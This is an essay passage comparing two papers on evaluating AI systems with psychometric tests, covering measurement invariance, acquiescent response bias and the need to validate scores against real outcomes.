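A test question's loading measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Psychologists estimate it from a sample of people, and it may be different for a model. For example, answers to "I enjoy parties" could depend strongly on extraversion in people but mainly on a habit of agreeing in a model. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members with the same level of the trait tend to give the same answers, whichever group they are in. Without it, equal scores don't mean equal amounts of the trait. The trait itself, which psychologists identified by studying how people differ, may not exist in a model.

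Sühr and colleagues also show how easily a model can seem human. On a personality test scored from 1 to 5, people's averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one sample. Many tests include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring for one of them. A model that answers 4 to everything, whatever the question, gets 4 for the first and 2 for the second, and its average of 3 falls within that range. Quoting Meehl, they call for tests that put a theory in "grave danger" of being wrong.

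Wang and colleagues argued in 2023 for evaluating AI with psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. They pointed out that nobody can test a general-purpose system on every task, so evaluators need to identify a few underlying qualities that predict performance on many tasks. They cite an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks, which found that three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained much of the difference between models. Evaluators would identify such qualities, write tests for them, then check the tests against outcomes such as users' satisfaction.

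The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues also warn against giving human tests to AI systems unchanged. In people, for example, quick thinking often goes with intelligence, but small language models tend to be faster than large ones without being more capable. Sühr and colleagues base their argument on psychologists' own theory of measurement. Both groups want tests designed for AI systems and validated on them.

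Wang and colleagues are too hopeful about what such tests could do. They write that a system with excellent communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving would let evaluators "confidently predict" its performance as a medical assistant, even in practices that don't exist yet. A century of personnel testing gives little reason for that confidence, since even the best methods, which sampled the actual job, gave results that varied widely from one setting to another. Sühr and colleagues' demand can also be stricter than a buyer needs. A buyer comparing two chatbots doesn't need to know whether either is honest in the way a person is, although the test must still work the same way for both.

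The differences between people and models are a good reason not to trust a borrowed test, such as an honesty questionnaire written for cashiers. But they don't count against borrowing the rule that whoever relies on a score must show that it predicts something relevant. That rule is a standard of proof that assumes nothing about minds, and an engineer could apply it to a test of steel. The differences even make it reasonable to ask for more proof. Albemarle Paper pleaded expense and had 105 employees to study, while a certifier can run thousands of trials, include systems that failed, and repeat the study for each new version. The certifier therefore has fewer excuses for acting on a score that nobody has checked.
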